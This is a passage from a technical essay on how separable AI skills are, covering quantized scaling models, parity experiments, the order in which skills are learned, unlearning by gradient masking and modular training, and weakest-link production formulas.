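and the removable loss is a power law in the number of quanta. If α is 1, for example, a network with 10 quanta lacks the right one for 5.8% of predictions, and a network with 100 lacks it for 0.6%. Every quantum arrives in a single step, but the steps are so numerous and mostly so small that the total looks smooth.

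If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the loss falls with size at the same exponent α. If a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum, rare quanta need very large datasets, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for size. At that rate, halving the removable loss would take more than 4,000 times as many quanta.

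The model supports the idea of a list of skills, but it does not predict a late jump in performance. A missing skill, or quantum, affects only the predictions that need it, and each new quantum is less useful than the one before. A jump would require tasks that need several quanta at once, which the simple version of the model leaves out.

### Sparse parity

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues invented a task called *multitask sparse parity*. The *parity* of a set of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The network receives a string of zeros and ones. The first few, the control bits, indicate which subtask to do, and the rest are task bits. Each subtask has its own fixed set of task bits, and the answer is the parity of that set. In this small instance there are three subtasks, which use task bits 1 and 4, 2 and 7, and 3 and 5:

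| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1011001 | 1st and 4th: 1, 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1011001 | 2nd and 7th: 0, 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 1011001 | 3rd and 5th: 1, 0 | 1 |

The network is given only the strings and the answers, so it has to learn which bits determine the answer. Identifying only one of the two bits doesn't help, because the answer depends equally on the other.

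The real experiment had 500 subtasks, each using 3 of 100 task bits. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, which made the tenth subtask about 25 times rarer than the first. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the mechanism can work in a real network. But parity is unusually favourable to it, since a partial solution reduces the loss by almost nothing.

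### Skills that only look independent

When subtasks arrive separately, it is tempting to conclude that the network treats each one independently. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, suggest that a difference in speed may be enough to create this impression. They replaced the network with a much simpler model that already contains a correct function for each subtask and only has to learn how strongly to use it. The strength R_k of skill k is the product of two parameters, and training has to raise it to a target S. Its growth follows

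dR_k/dT = 2η p_k R_k (S − R_k)

where T is training time, η sets the size of the training steps and p_k is again the frequency of the skill. Growth is slow when R_k is tiny, speeds up as R_k rises, and stops when R_k reaches S, which gives an S-shaped curve. Frequency affects only the speed, so every skill follows the same curve stretched by a factor of 1/p_k. With α = 0.6, a value from one of their experiments, the second skill takes about 3 times as long as the first and the fifth takes about 13 times as long.

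The skills in this model can't interact because its equations treat each one separately. An ordinary network has to learn every skill with the same neurons. Even so, after Nam and colleagues fitted one constant to a network that learned a single skill, their model predicted fairly well when a network with 1,000 hidden neurons would learn each of five skills. They speculate that training changes the parameters behind common skills much faster than those behind rare ones, so the common skills have nearly finished changing by the time a rare one starts to develop, leaving little chance for interference.

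On this account, independence is partly a product of the training data. Two equally common skills would develop at the same time and could interfere. Skills interacted somewhat even in these experiments. Networks given only a few examples of a rare skill learned less of it than the model predicted, perhaps because they treated those examples as noise in the more common skills. When the hidden layer was very small, learning a rarer skill made some networks worse at a more common one, so the skills were competing for neurons.

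### Prerequisites

Quanta in the 2023 model have no prerequisites. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) adds prerequisites by allowing several control bits to be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits in the subtasks whose control bits are on. With four subtasks of four bits each, the composite task is to find the parity of 16 bits out of 64.

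They trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple subtasks and the composite, and 27 learned the composite within two billion samples. Those that succeeded usually needed no more than 200 million samples, only a fifth of which were composite problems. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite alone, and none learned it within two billion samples.

The likely reason is the number of possible answers. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but nearly 500 trillion ways to choose 16. Training faces a difficulty similar to that of a blind search, because a network gets almost no signal until it has most of the 16 bits. The simple subtasks help in the same way as the clicks in Simon's faulty safe, which let the burglar solve one dial at a time. Once a network can compute the four small parities, it only has to combine the four resulting bits.

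Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. Networks with one hidden layer did learn much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer so that the total number of parameters matched did not help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even these shallow networks did far better than networks trained on the composite alone, so training on the simple subtasks must also help in some way that doesn't require a second layer.

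Skills like these are separable in only one direction, because a network can easily learn the simple subtasks without the composite task but can't easily learn the composite without them. This is a difficulty for any plan to build a specialist model by training it only on the specialist's work. It is less of a problem for the missing-piece argument, in which the model already has every other skill and may therefore learn the last one quickly. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived", and they note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text first.

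### Distinct in time but not in place

Michaud and colleagues then tested whether they could separate skills in a trained network by *pruning*, or permanently removing neurons. They trained networks on two families of subtasks, each with three simple subtasks and a composite of all three. The families shared no task bits. They wanted the pruned networks to still perform the first family's composite but not the second's.

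Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least to the first composite, then briefly trained what remained. This training was too short to teach a composite from nothing, so any skill that returned must have partly survived the pruning. They removed as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy on the first composite. In many networks they could also recover some performance on the second, and some neurons mattered to subtasks in both families. In other networks, which differed only in layer width and random seed, the pruning removed the second composite for good. The pruning method was simple, and a better one might have separated the skills more often.

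The two results are compatible because a network can learn two skills at different times and still store both in the same weights. Suppose two weights start at 0 and end at 2 and 4, the numbers from the earlier example of rotated signals. Learning arithmetic moves both weights to 3. Learning French later moves them in a different direction, lowering the first to 2 and raising the second to 4. This does not affect arithmetic, which depends only on the average of the two weights, but setting either weight to zero now damages both skills.

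Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for skills in these directions of change. At each stage of training, they divided up the change in loss on each example:

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss along the direction × distance moved along it)

The method adds a small correction for curvature, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction. It was tested on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, where one skill is carrying a 1 from the previous column. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves could not pick out this skill, since only 51% of the examples in the best group involved carrying. The best group reached 79% when the loss was split by individual weights and 97% when it was split by direction. Splitting the loss produces many more groups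 to choose from, which explains part of the improvement over ordinary loss curves. Directions would be expected to do better than individual weights if carrying developed at its own time but in shared weights.

Skills do not have to share neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained the pruning networks for another 10,000 steps on the first composite alone, with a penalty on the total strength of each neuron's connections, which pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the task needs them. They could then prune more neurons, and the networks did not recover the second composite at any level of pruning. Gradient masking is instead meant to keep skills separate from the start of training, by letting each kind of example change only chosen parts of the network.

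They also pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to specialise it in Python code. Removing the components that seemed least important to Python did less immediate harm than removing random ones, but after more training on Python the two versions performed equally well. They conclude that their method did not find a distinct set of Python neurons. This is weaker evidence than the parity result, because the retraining may have rebuilt whatever the random pruning destroyed. They also did not check what happened to the model's other skills.

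### What decides the order

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, published in September, combine frequency and prerequisites in one rule. A network's next quantum is the available one with the highest

priority = demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the fraction of examples that need the quantum, and conditional complexity measures how hard it is to learn given what the network already has. Priority is demand divided by conditional complexity. Suppose one quantum has a demand of 10% and a complexity of 5, for a priority of 0.02, and another has a demand of 4% and a complexity of 1, for a priority of 0.04. The network learns the second quantum first. But if it had already learned something that cut the first quantum's complexity from 5 to 1, that quantum's priority would be 0.10 and the network would learn it first.

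An experiment on 64 parity tasks of matched difficulty tested the role of demand. The more common tasks were learned earlier (rank correlation −0.80), and the average loss fell over a period 22.6 times as long as the loss on a typical single task did.

In another experiment, each task had two parts, and the answer was 0 if both parts were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that has learned only one part can determine the answer when that part is 0 but can do no better than chance when it is 1, so its loss should be half a bit. One network's loss on such a task fell to about half a bit when the network learned the first part, stayed there for more than 10,000 training steps, and dropped to zero around the time it learned the second. On a test that marks answers right or wrong, a skill like this would look half-learned for most of its development, even though the network learned each part abruptly.

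The order can also change with the data. Minniti and colleagues built pairs of tasks in which a "child" task was defined using the answer to its "parent". When the child appeared only slightly more often in training than the parent, the network learned the parent first in all 96 cases. When the child appeared five times as often, the network learned the child first in 73 of the 96. Learning the parent first was therefore useful but not required, since the network could learn the child directly from enough examples. The 16-bit composite was too hard to learn directly. Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another thus depends on how hard the second skill is to learn directly and how much practice the data provide, as well as on how a person would define the skills.

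The theory's weakest claim is that learning is all-or-nothing. Minniti and colleagues trained a small transformer to write numbers in words, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". They extracted 13 candidate quanta from its training history, and a simplified model built from these chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. The extraction method treated each example as either needing a quantum or not, and allowed only positive progress. With these restrictions, the quanta explained 45% to 53% of the variation in how training affected the examples, while the same number of unrestricted components explained 75% to 79%. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that training steps that helped on average made performance on some examples worse. The theory also allows several quanta to share parameters, so a developer with a complete list of them still would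 not know which part of the network to change.

### Partly learned skills

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (October 2026), Tsiokos built a task in which an upper skill depends on a lower one, and measured how much of the lower skill a network learns from training only on the upper one. Competence is "jagged" when the average error is low but the network fails on particular inputs.

On each turn, the network reads a board of four records, each of which places a mass in one of five slots. The lower skill is adding up the mass in each slot. The upper skill is predicting whether the total in slot 1 of the next board will be low, neutral or high. The correct probabilities depend on a hidden switch. A high total in slot 1 turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The probabilities of low, neutral and high are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when the switch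 is off, and 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 when it is on. To make this prediction, the network has to classify the total in slot 1 and remember the state of the switch, but it can ignore the other four slots.

After training on the upper skill alone, the network had learned the part of the lower skill that it needed, but not perfectly. A simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from the network's activity on 97% to 98% of boards, but the totals of the other slots on only 5% to 10%, down from an average of 30% before training. The network's average error was tiny, yet on the worst test sequences its probabilities were off by about 0.25, as much as if it had the switch completely wrong. In a later experiment, three networks misread 58, 328 and 87 of the 24,435 possible boards, and nearly all of these had a slot 1 total close to a boundary between categories.

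Tsiokos also trained networks to report the totals as a second output. This alone did not stop the misreadings, because the prediction did not use that output. Connecting the two helped:

| How the totals reach the prediction | Boards misread (three runs) |
|---|---|
| Learned totals, not connected | 331, 725, 637 |
| Learned totals, connected from a fixed copy | 259, 69, 58 |
| Learned totals, connected while still training | 117, 43, 39 |
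| Exact totals, supplied as numbers on a scale | 317, 121, 10 |
| Exact totals, with a separate input for each value | 0, 0, 2 |

A network can have a skill in a form that its other skills hardly use. The last step in the missing-piece argument could therefore be a connection between skills the model already has. But connecting the skills was not always enough, since only one of the three networks passed every test of prediction, even with exact totals and separate inputs.

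Further training easily damaged the lower skill. Tsiokos took three networks that added up one slot correctly in all 1,555 test cases and trained them on the upper skill only. After a single update, they were right in 393, 5 and 518 cases. With an update one-tenth as large, they were right in 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553. In a separate experiment, networks that kept practising the lower skill retained it almost perfectly, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' results from training a language model on several domains together. These networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and exact correctness is a demanding standard, since a slight shift can make a barely correct answer wrong. The experiment still shows that whether a developer can add one skill without damaging another depends on the training procedure as well as on the skills.

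### From toy tasks to language models

The evidence for all-or-nothing learning is weaker in language models than in parity networks. In a 2023 paper, Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual word predictions across Pythia models of increasing size. For some predictions, the loss dropped sharply at one size, as if they depended on a single quantum, but for most it fell at several sizes. Those predictions could depend on many quanta, or their improvement could be truly gradual. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything is discrete probably their riskiest.

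"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also searched for quanta in the smallest Pythia model by grouping predictions that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, the model was continuing a numbered sequence. In most of the others, it was predicting the same word each time, which makes it harder to tell whether the predictions share a skill or only an answer. The sizes of the groups followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicted. The difference is within the paper's margin of error, but that margin is wide, at least 0.2 either way.

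Hidden breakthroughs seem to occur when models train on ordinary text. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and examined 26 directions of change. In 22 of them, at least one group of examples had a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the model got better at one kind of noun phrase while getting worse at a similar kind, so it did not learn even these small skills fully separately. The method needs very frequent snapshots of the model during training, which makes it hard to apply to large models.

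Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, ran 91 simple tests on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout their training. Some tests were composites of others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each test. The models learned to copy early, then to change the case of letters, form plurals and translate words, and they learned most composites later. The order was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.81), even though they came from four families with different training data.

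This does not show that the models were adding separate skills. If each model had a single ability that grew steadily, every model would still pass easy tests before hard ones. That could also explain why models master divisibility rules before dice problems. Tests that a model never passed were tied for last place, which also raises the correlation between models that failed the same ones. The correlation fell to 0.53 when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached half of its own best score. They think this measure is misleading because a weak model can reach half of a very low score early.

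Prerequisites also look less strict than in the parity experiments. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than the simple tasks it was built from. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. The snapshots were about 20 billion words or word pieces apart, so some of the 54 may be ties whose true order is unknown. Liu and colleagues observed existing training runs without removing any simple tasks from the data, so they can't say whether a model would, like the parity networks, fail to learn a composite task without its parts.

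They tested whether the learning curves of some tasks could predict those of others. They estimated each composite task's curve from the curves of tasks that produced similar activity in the model. The estimates were off by about 11 percentage points on average when they used both simple and composite tasks, and by about 24 points when they used simple tasks alone. The shape of the estimated curves was nearly as accurate with simple tasks alone, so those tasks predicted fairly well when a model would improve at a composite task, but not how good it would become.

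## Removing one capability and measuring what else is lost

Another test of separability is to delete one capability permanently and measure what else the model loses. Researchers call this deletion *unlearning*, and most study it for safety, so that a developer could release a model without dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. Unlearning is a more demanding test than ablation because a model with a few neurons switched off may retain most of an ability it no longer shows. Researchers who want lasting removal therefore also check how much new training it takes to restore the ability.

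### Forget set, retain set and adjacent domain

Under the strict definition that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give in *Position*, a model has unlearned a precisely specified part of its training data (the *forget set*) if it behaves almost exactly like a model trained from scratch on only the rest (the *retain set*). Some wider losses are then correct. If biology articles help a model learn medicine, a model trained without them will be worse at medicine, and so should the unlearned one. Yoon and colleagues complain that much of the unlearning work on language models only stops a model from giving certain answers.

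The *adjacent domain* is the retained knowledge closest to the forget set, such as medicine and chemistry when the target is biology. A method that removes a model's knowledge of biology and leaves history intact may still badly damage its knowledge of medicine, so careful studies score the adjacent domain separately.

Stronger removal usually does more damage elsewhere, so one pair of scores isn't enough to judge a method. Researchers instead try several strengths and plot the target knowledge removed against the other knowledge lost. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) gives figures for an arithmetic task at several learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the parameters:

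| Learning rate | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on forget set |
|---|---|---|
| before removal | 88% | 87% |
| 0.000007 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.000008 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.00002 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 80% | 28% |

At a rate of 0.000008, the model lost 85 points on the forget set and only 6 on the retain set. Removing the last 2 points from the forget score lowered the retain score by another 7. A rate of 0.00003 did worse than 0.000008 on both sets, so it doesn't belong on the curve, which joins only the settings that no other setting beats on both. If the two sets were perfectly separable, the forget score could fall to zero while the retain score stayed level, whereas both would fall together if the sets were thoroughly entangled.

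To compare two models, researchers reduce the target capability by the same amount in each and measure how much their other capabilities decline. A small decline is stronger evidence that the capability is separable than a large decline is that it isn't, because a large decline may only mean that the removal method was imprecise.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) choose in advance which part of a network will store knowledge of biology and train the network to store it there, rather than searching for it after training. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, sets some values in the gradient to zero. The gradient is the list of small parameter changes computed from each training example.

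In every layer of a network with 254 million parameters, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They then treated the training text in three ways:

| Training text | State of the network while reading | Parameters the text may update |
|---|---|---|
| Articles labelled as biology | all parts on | only the reserved parts |
| A random 10% of other articles | reserved parts off | only the unreserved parts |
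| The remaining 90% of other articles | all parts on | all parameters |

When the network trains on a biology article, all of its parameters can contribute to its predictions, but only the reserved ones are updated. Training on articles with the reserved parameters turned off makes the rest of the network learn to work without them. When training ends, the researchers set every reserved parameter to zero, which deletes whatever the network stored there.

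Training on 90% of the articles without masking helps with imperfect labels, since an article labelled as being about a disease may contain a good deal of biology. Once the reserved parts have specialised in biology, unlabelled biology tends to change them more than it changes the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller network trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to be removed. In one run, 144 million words or word pieces of Spanish had no label. After the reserved parts were deleted, the network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary network trained on about 1 million. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network when the network was larger, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

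### Deleting biology from a Wikipedia model

The biology experiment used English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared gradient masking with *data filtering*, which leaves text out of training. Their weak filter dropped the biology articles, and their strict filter also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each model's losses as a compute penalty. A 95% penalty on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute.

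| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% to 6% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects because the compute saved by filtering went to training them on more general text. Gradient masking slowed general learning by about 6% according to the paper's main text, or 5% according to its detailed comparison.

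Removing biology barely affected the model's knowledge of history but considerably reduced its knowledge of medicine and chemistry. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since even the weak filter, which kept every medical article, made the model slightly worse at the adjacent subjects. The final penalties are also not directly comparable, because the models lost different amounts of biology. When Shilov and colleagues compared models at equal performance on the adjacent subjects, gradient masking had removed more biology than either filter.

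They then retrained the models on biology until each matched the ordinary model. This took 92 million words or word pieces of biology text after either gradient masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and only 13 million after *representation misdirection*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the target subject. By this measure, gradient masking removed biology knowledge about as thoroughly as never showing the model the articles, while representation misdirection mostly suppressed it.

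An appendix to the paper reports a weakness in this result. The masked network already had a penalty of 85% on biology before the deletion, and the deletion raised it only to 99%. The network had never learned biology well, because the reserved parts were small and nothing else could adapt to the subject. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and also let biology articles update some shared parameters. Its penalty on biology was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. Sharing parameters therefore helped the network learn biology but made the removal less complete.

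*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a network with a large core that is always on and a small module for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text from a domain always updated that domain's module and updated the core half of the time. At 800 million parameters, the network did about as well in domains whose modules were on as a model trained on text from those domains. In domains whose modules were off, it did about as badly as a model that had never seen such text. Switching on all four modules together did not weaken any of them. Gradually turning up one module raised its capability to the ordinary level without changing performance on core text.

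Such a network can lack one capability while performing well at the rest, then gain it without harming the others, as the missing-piece argument requires. But its designers built it for this purpose and trained its core together with the modules. The separation also became clearer as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language from any text, so leaving out a subject harms them less. They also warn that two capabilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method.

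### Does entanglement cause the damage?

These experiments change how the network learns biology, so they do not show whether entanglement is the reason that removing a capability from a trained model does so much damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) tested this by changing only the model and keeping the data and removal methods the same.

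They trained six networks on Wikipedia with the same layout as the 254-million-parameter one. The first had ordinary training throughout. The others switched to gradient masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, and kept their reserved parts afterwards. To measure entanglement, they averaged each network's final-layer activity over each test passage and compared the biology passages with the rest. On all three measures used, the biology passages differed more from the rest in networks with more masking, and the largest change came between 40% and 60%.

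The researchers then applied three standard removal methods to each network and compared the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

| Removal method | What it trains the network to do | Damage to retained knowledge in the least entangled networks |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | predict biology badly and other text well | about 4 times lower than in the ordinary network |
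| Weight divergence regularisation | predict other text well with parameters far from their old values | 1.3 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | have random activity on biology and unchanged activity on other text | about 4 times lower |

The evidence is strongest for gradient ascent, which did clearly less damage to the networks with at least 60% masking than to the rest. For weight divergence, the differences are within the margin of error. Representation misdirection did so little damage to any network that a fourfold difference is tiny in absolute terms, and the network with 20% masking lost as little as the least entangled ones. On the adjacent subjects, gradient ascent again did about four times less damage to the least entangled networks. Weight divergence put the networks in the same order, but with overlapping margins of error, and representation misdirection showed no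 clear order.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Gradient masking changes the whole course of training and may change other properties too. It gathers biology into a few known heads and neurons, and a concentrated subject might be easier to remove whatever its activity looks like. The networks may also have started with different levels of biology knowledge. Full masking left the earlier network poor at the subject, so an equal rise in loss may not mean an equal loss of knowledge in all six. The study also used only one network at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs could affect the order. It still rules out differences in the text or in the removal method, the most obvious alternative explanations.

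### Moving knowledge in models that are already trained

Most developers start with a finished model, in which the target knowledge is already mixed with everything else. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) measured the extent of this mixing in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the most important fifth of the components accounted for 47% to 58% of the measured effect on the answers, and the rest was spread across many other components. In one model, editing 1% of the parameters cut accuracy on these questions from 62% to 41% and kept 96% of general performance. Editing 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points and kept 92% of general performance.

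In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move such knowledge into parts that a developer can take out. They used *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small blocks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each word. They worked in four steps:

1. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that hazardous text used most in comparison with general text.
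2. They trained the model so that hazardous text updated only the new experts and the router, while general text trained the original experts with the new ones switched off.
3. They removed the new experts.
4. They applied a light round of representation misdirection to what remained.

Removing the new experts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 83% to 32%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy fell much less on a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82% to 77%, and on arithmetic word problems, from 86% to 83%. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back, accuracy on the biology questions returned to 81%, so most of that knowledge was in them. Further general training after the removal raised accuracy on those questions only to 43%.

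A control experiment in another model, Intern-S2, strengthens the case. Removing the new experts cut accuracy from 79% to 64%, while removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 79%. But 64% is still far above chance, because much of the knowledge had stayed in the original parts, and the final clean-up had to deal with it. Knowledge seems harder to isolate once it has spread through a model than when training confines it from the start.

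The unintended losses were again mostly in closely related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the academic test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in its score. In the one exception, removing cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4 lowered its score on arithmetic word problems from 71% to 54%. The score returned to 70% after further general training, so the removal probably disrupted the skill without deleting it.

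### How training decides what is separable

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons devoted to any academic subject in ordinary models, but training with gradient masking creates such neurons. The two kinds of network can have the same architecture and be trained on the same articles. Whether biology is separable within a model therefore depends on both the subject and how the model was trained. Michaud and colleagues' toy networks also became easier to prune cleanly after extra training that favoured fewer neurons.

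Developers can make a network's capabilities more separable, but the network then learns more slowly or needs a more complicated design. Companies that train mainly for high scores have little reason to accept these drawbacks. Entanglement in today's models may therefore result as much from developers' priorities as from any limit on what networks can do.

Ordinary training can also produce a model that lacks a capability if the relevant data is removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and passages from documents and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on the remaining text. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and it scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. Filtering lowered its biology scores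 slightly and did not lower its scores in other subjects. Medicine can thus be learned largely separately from other subjects, at least those less related to it than biology. The effect grew with model size, as in Roland and colleagues' experiments.

### Facts are easier to delete than skills

Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge of a subject, but the missing-piece argument is more often about skills such as reasoning, planning or learning on the job. Even defining a forget set for those skills is hard. A researcher can collect the biology articles in an encyclopedia, but no similar collection would contain all the reasoning, because arguments and calculations appear in writing on every subject. A retain set without any reasoning would also be useless for training.

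Yoon and colleagues describe a related problem with skills that a model derives from its training data. Suppose a company trains a model on worked solutions to maths problems and later has to remove their influence. The model might fail every original problem but still be better at new ones than if it had never seen the solutions. The removal would then pass a test on the deleted material, although the skill is still there.

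Facts and reasoning are partly separable. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted directions in a language model's weights by how much the average loss responds to a change along them. The more texts a direction matters for, the larger its effect on the average. They deleted the directions with small effects from three layers of OLMo-2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

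| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting passages from the training data | 3% to 16% |

The maths result suggests that "maths" combines at least two abilities, choosing a method and doing the arithmetic. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts much more than common ones.

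Merullo and colleagues showed only half of a double dissociation, because they did not also remove reasoning while keeping the memorised material. Other removal methods separate knowledge from reasoning less cleanly. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that deleting hazardous facts from models trained to reason step by step significantly lowered their scores on hard maths and science problems. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found the same kind of damage in models that handle both images and text, where every tested method that changed the parameters weakened reasoning.

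Few studies have tried to remove a skill. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried it with solving maths problems, writing Python and understanding particular languages. Their better method cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and usually reduced performance on other skills by less than 10%. However, it detects questions that call for the skill and declines to answer them, so the skill stays in the parameters.

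*Reveal and Release* (2025) changed a model's parameters to remove its coding ability while training it to keep its maths ability, and the model's score on one set of coding problems fell to zero. A score of zero is harder to interpret for a skill than for a fact, because a model that can no longer write a valid program might still be able to plan one, just as a model can work out which sum to do and still get the sum wrong.

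## What remains of weakest-link reasoning if skills overlap

The missing-piece argument assumes that a model's skills are complements, so one weak skill holds back all the strong ones. How much it holds them back depends on the formula relating inputs to output. Economists have developed several such formulas for workers, machines and tasks, and these can also describe skills. If skills overlap so much that none can fall far behind, the last improvement adds little under most of these formulas. But some weakest-link arguments are about tasks in the economy rather than skills inside a model, and overlap affects those arguments much less.

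### Minimum, product and the cases between

The strictest formula is the minimum:

Y = min(x_1, x_2, …, x_n)

In a weakest-link model, output equals the smallest input, so improving any other input doesn't raise output. *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (2026) traces the idea to the chemist Justus von Liebig, who proposed in 1840 that the scarcest resource limits a plant's growth. The idea is often illustrated with a barrel, which holds water only up to its shortest board.

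The product is a little more forgiving:

Y = x_1 × x_2 × … × x_n

The economist Michael Kremer built his "O-ring" model of economic development on this idea in 1993, naming it after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). If each x is the chance that one part works, Y is the chance that they all work. Raising one part's reliability from 50% to 100% adds 50 points to Y if nine other parts are perfect, but only 19 points if each of the nine works 90% of the time. If every skill is either present (1) or absent (0), the product and the minimum are equal, and DINA is the same rule with slips and guesses added.

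Most economic models use a more flexible formula:

Y = (a_1 x_1^ρ + … + a_n x_n^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a add up to 1. The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose the first input becomes 10% more expensive relative to the second. If σ is 0.5, a producer who wants to keep costs down will use about 5% less of the first relative to the second. If σ is 0, the producer won't change the mix, and the formula becomes the minimum. If σ is 1, the formula becomes a weighted product, and as σ grows large it approaches a weighted average. Economists call the formula constant-elasticity because σ is the same at every level of the inputs. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and production needs all of them.

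With ten equally weighted inputs and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula is

Y = 1 / (0.1/x_1 + … + 0.1/x_10)

If nine inputs are at 100 and one is at 1, output is 1/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 9.2. Raising the last input to 100 raises output to 100, about an elevenfold increase. Raising the other nine instead, even without limit, would bring output to at most 10.

Now suppose the inputs overlap, so that work on the other nine has already brought the weak one up to 50. Output is then 91, and the last improvement adds only 9. The same comparison at other elasticities gives:

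| Elasticity | Output with the weak input at 1 | Output with the weak input at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum) | 1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 1 (weighted product) | 63 | 93 |
| very large (average) | 90 | 95 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output nearly doubles, from 53 to 100, only if the input that catches up started as low as 10. Large jumps therefore require both strong complementarity and a very large gap.

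The inputs in weakest-link reasoning are amounts of useful work, not benchmark scores. A model that scores 50% on a coding test may do much less than half as much useful coding as one that scores 100%, because a single serious bug can make a program worthless. High correlations between benchmark scores therefore don't show that a model's weakest input is close to half that of a model scoring 100%.

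### Tasks that need two abilities

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, looked for this pattern within individual models. They wrote 100 prompts for each of seven capabilities, including reasoning, coding, tool use and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning. Experts rated sample answers from 1 to 5, and a language model then graded 17 models from 2024 or earlier, using those ratings as a guide.

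Of the 58 scores on combined tasks, 38 were lower than both of the model's scores on the separate capabilities. The other 20 fell between the two but closer to the lower one. Zhong and colleagues then used written instructions to strengthen one capability at a time. Strengthening the weaker capability raised the combined score substantially, while changing the stronger one often made little difference.

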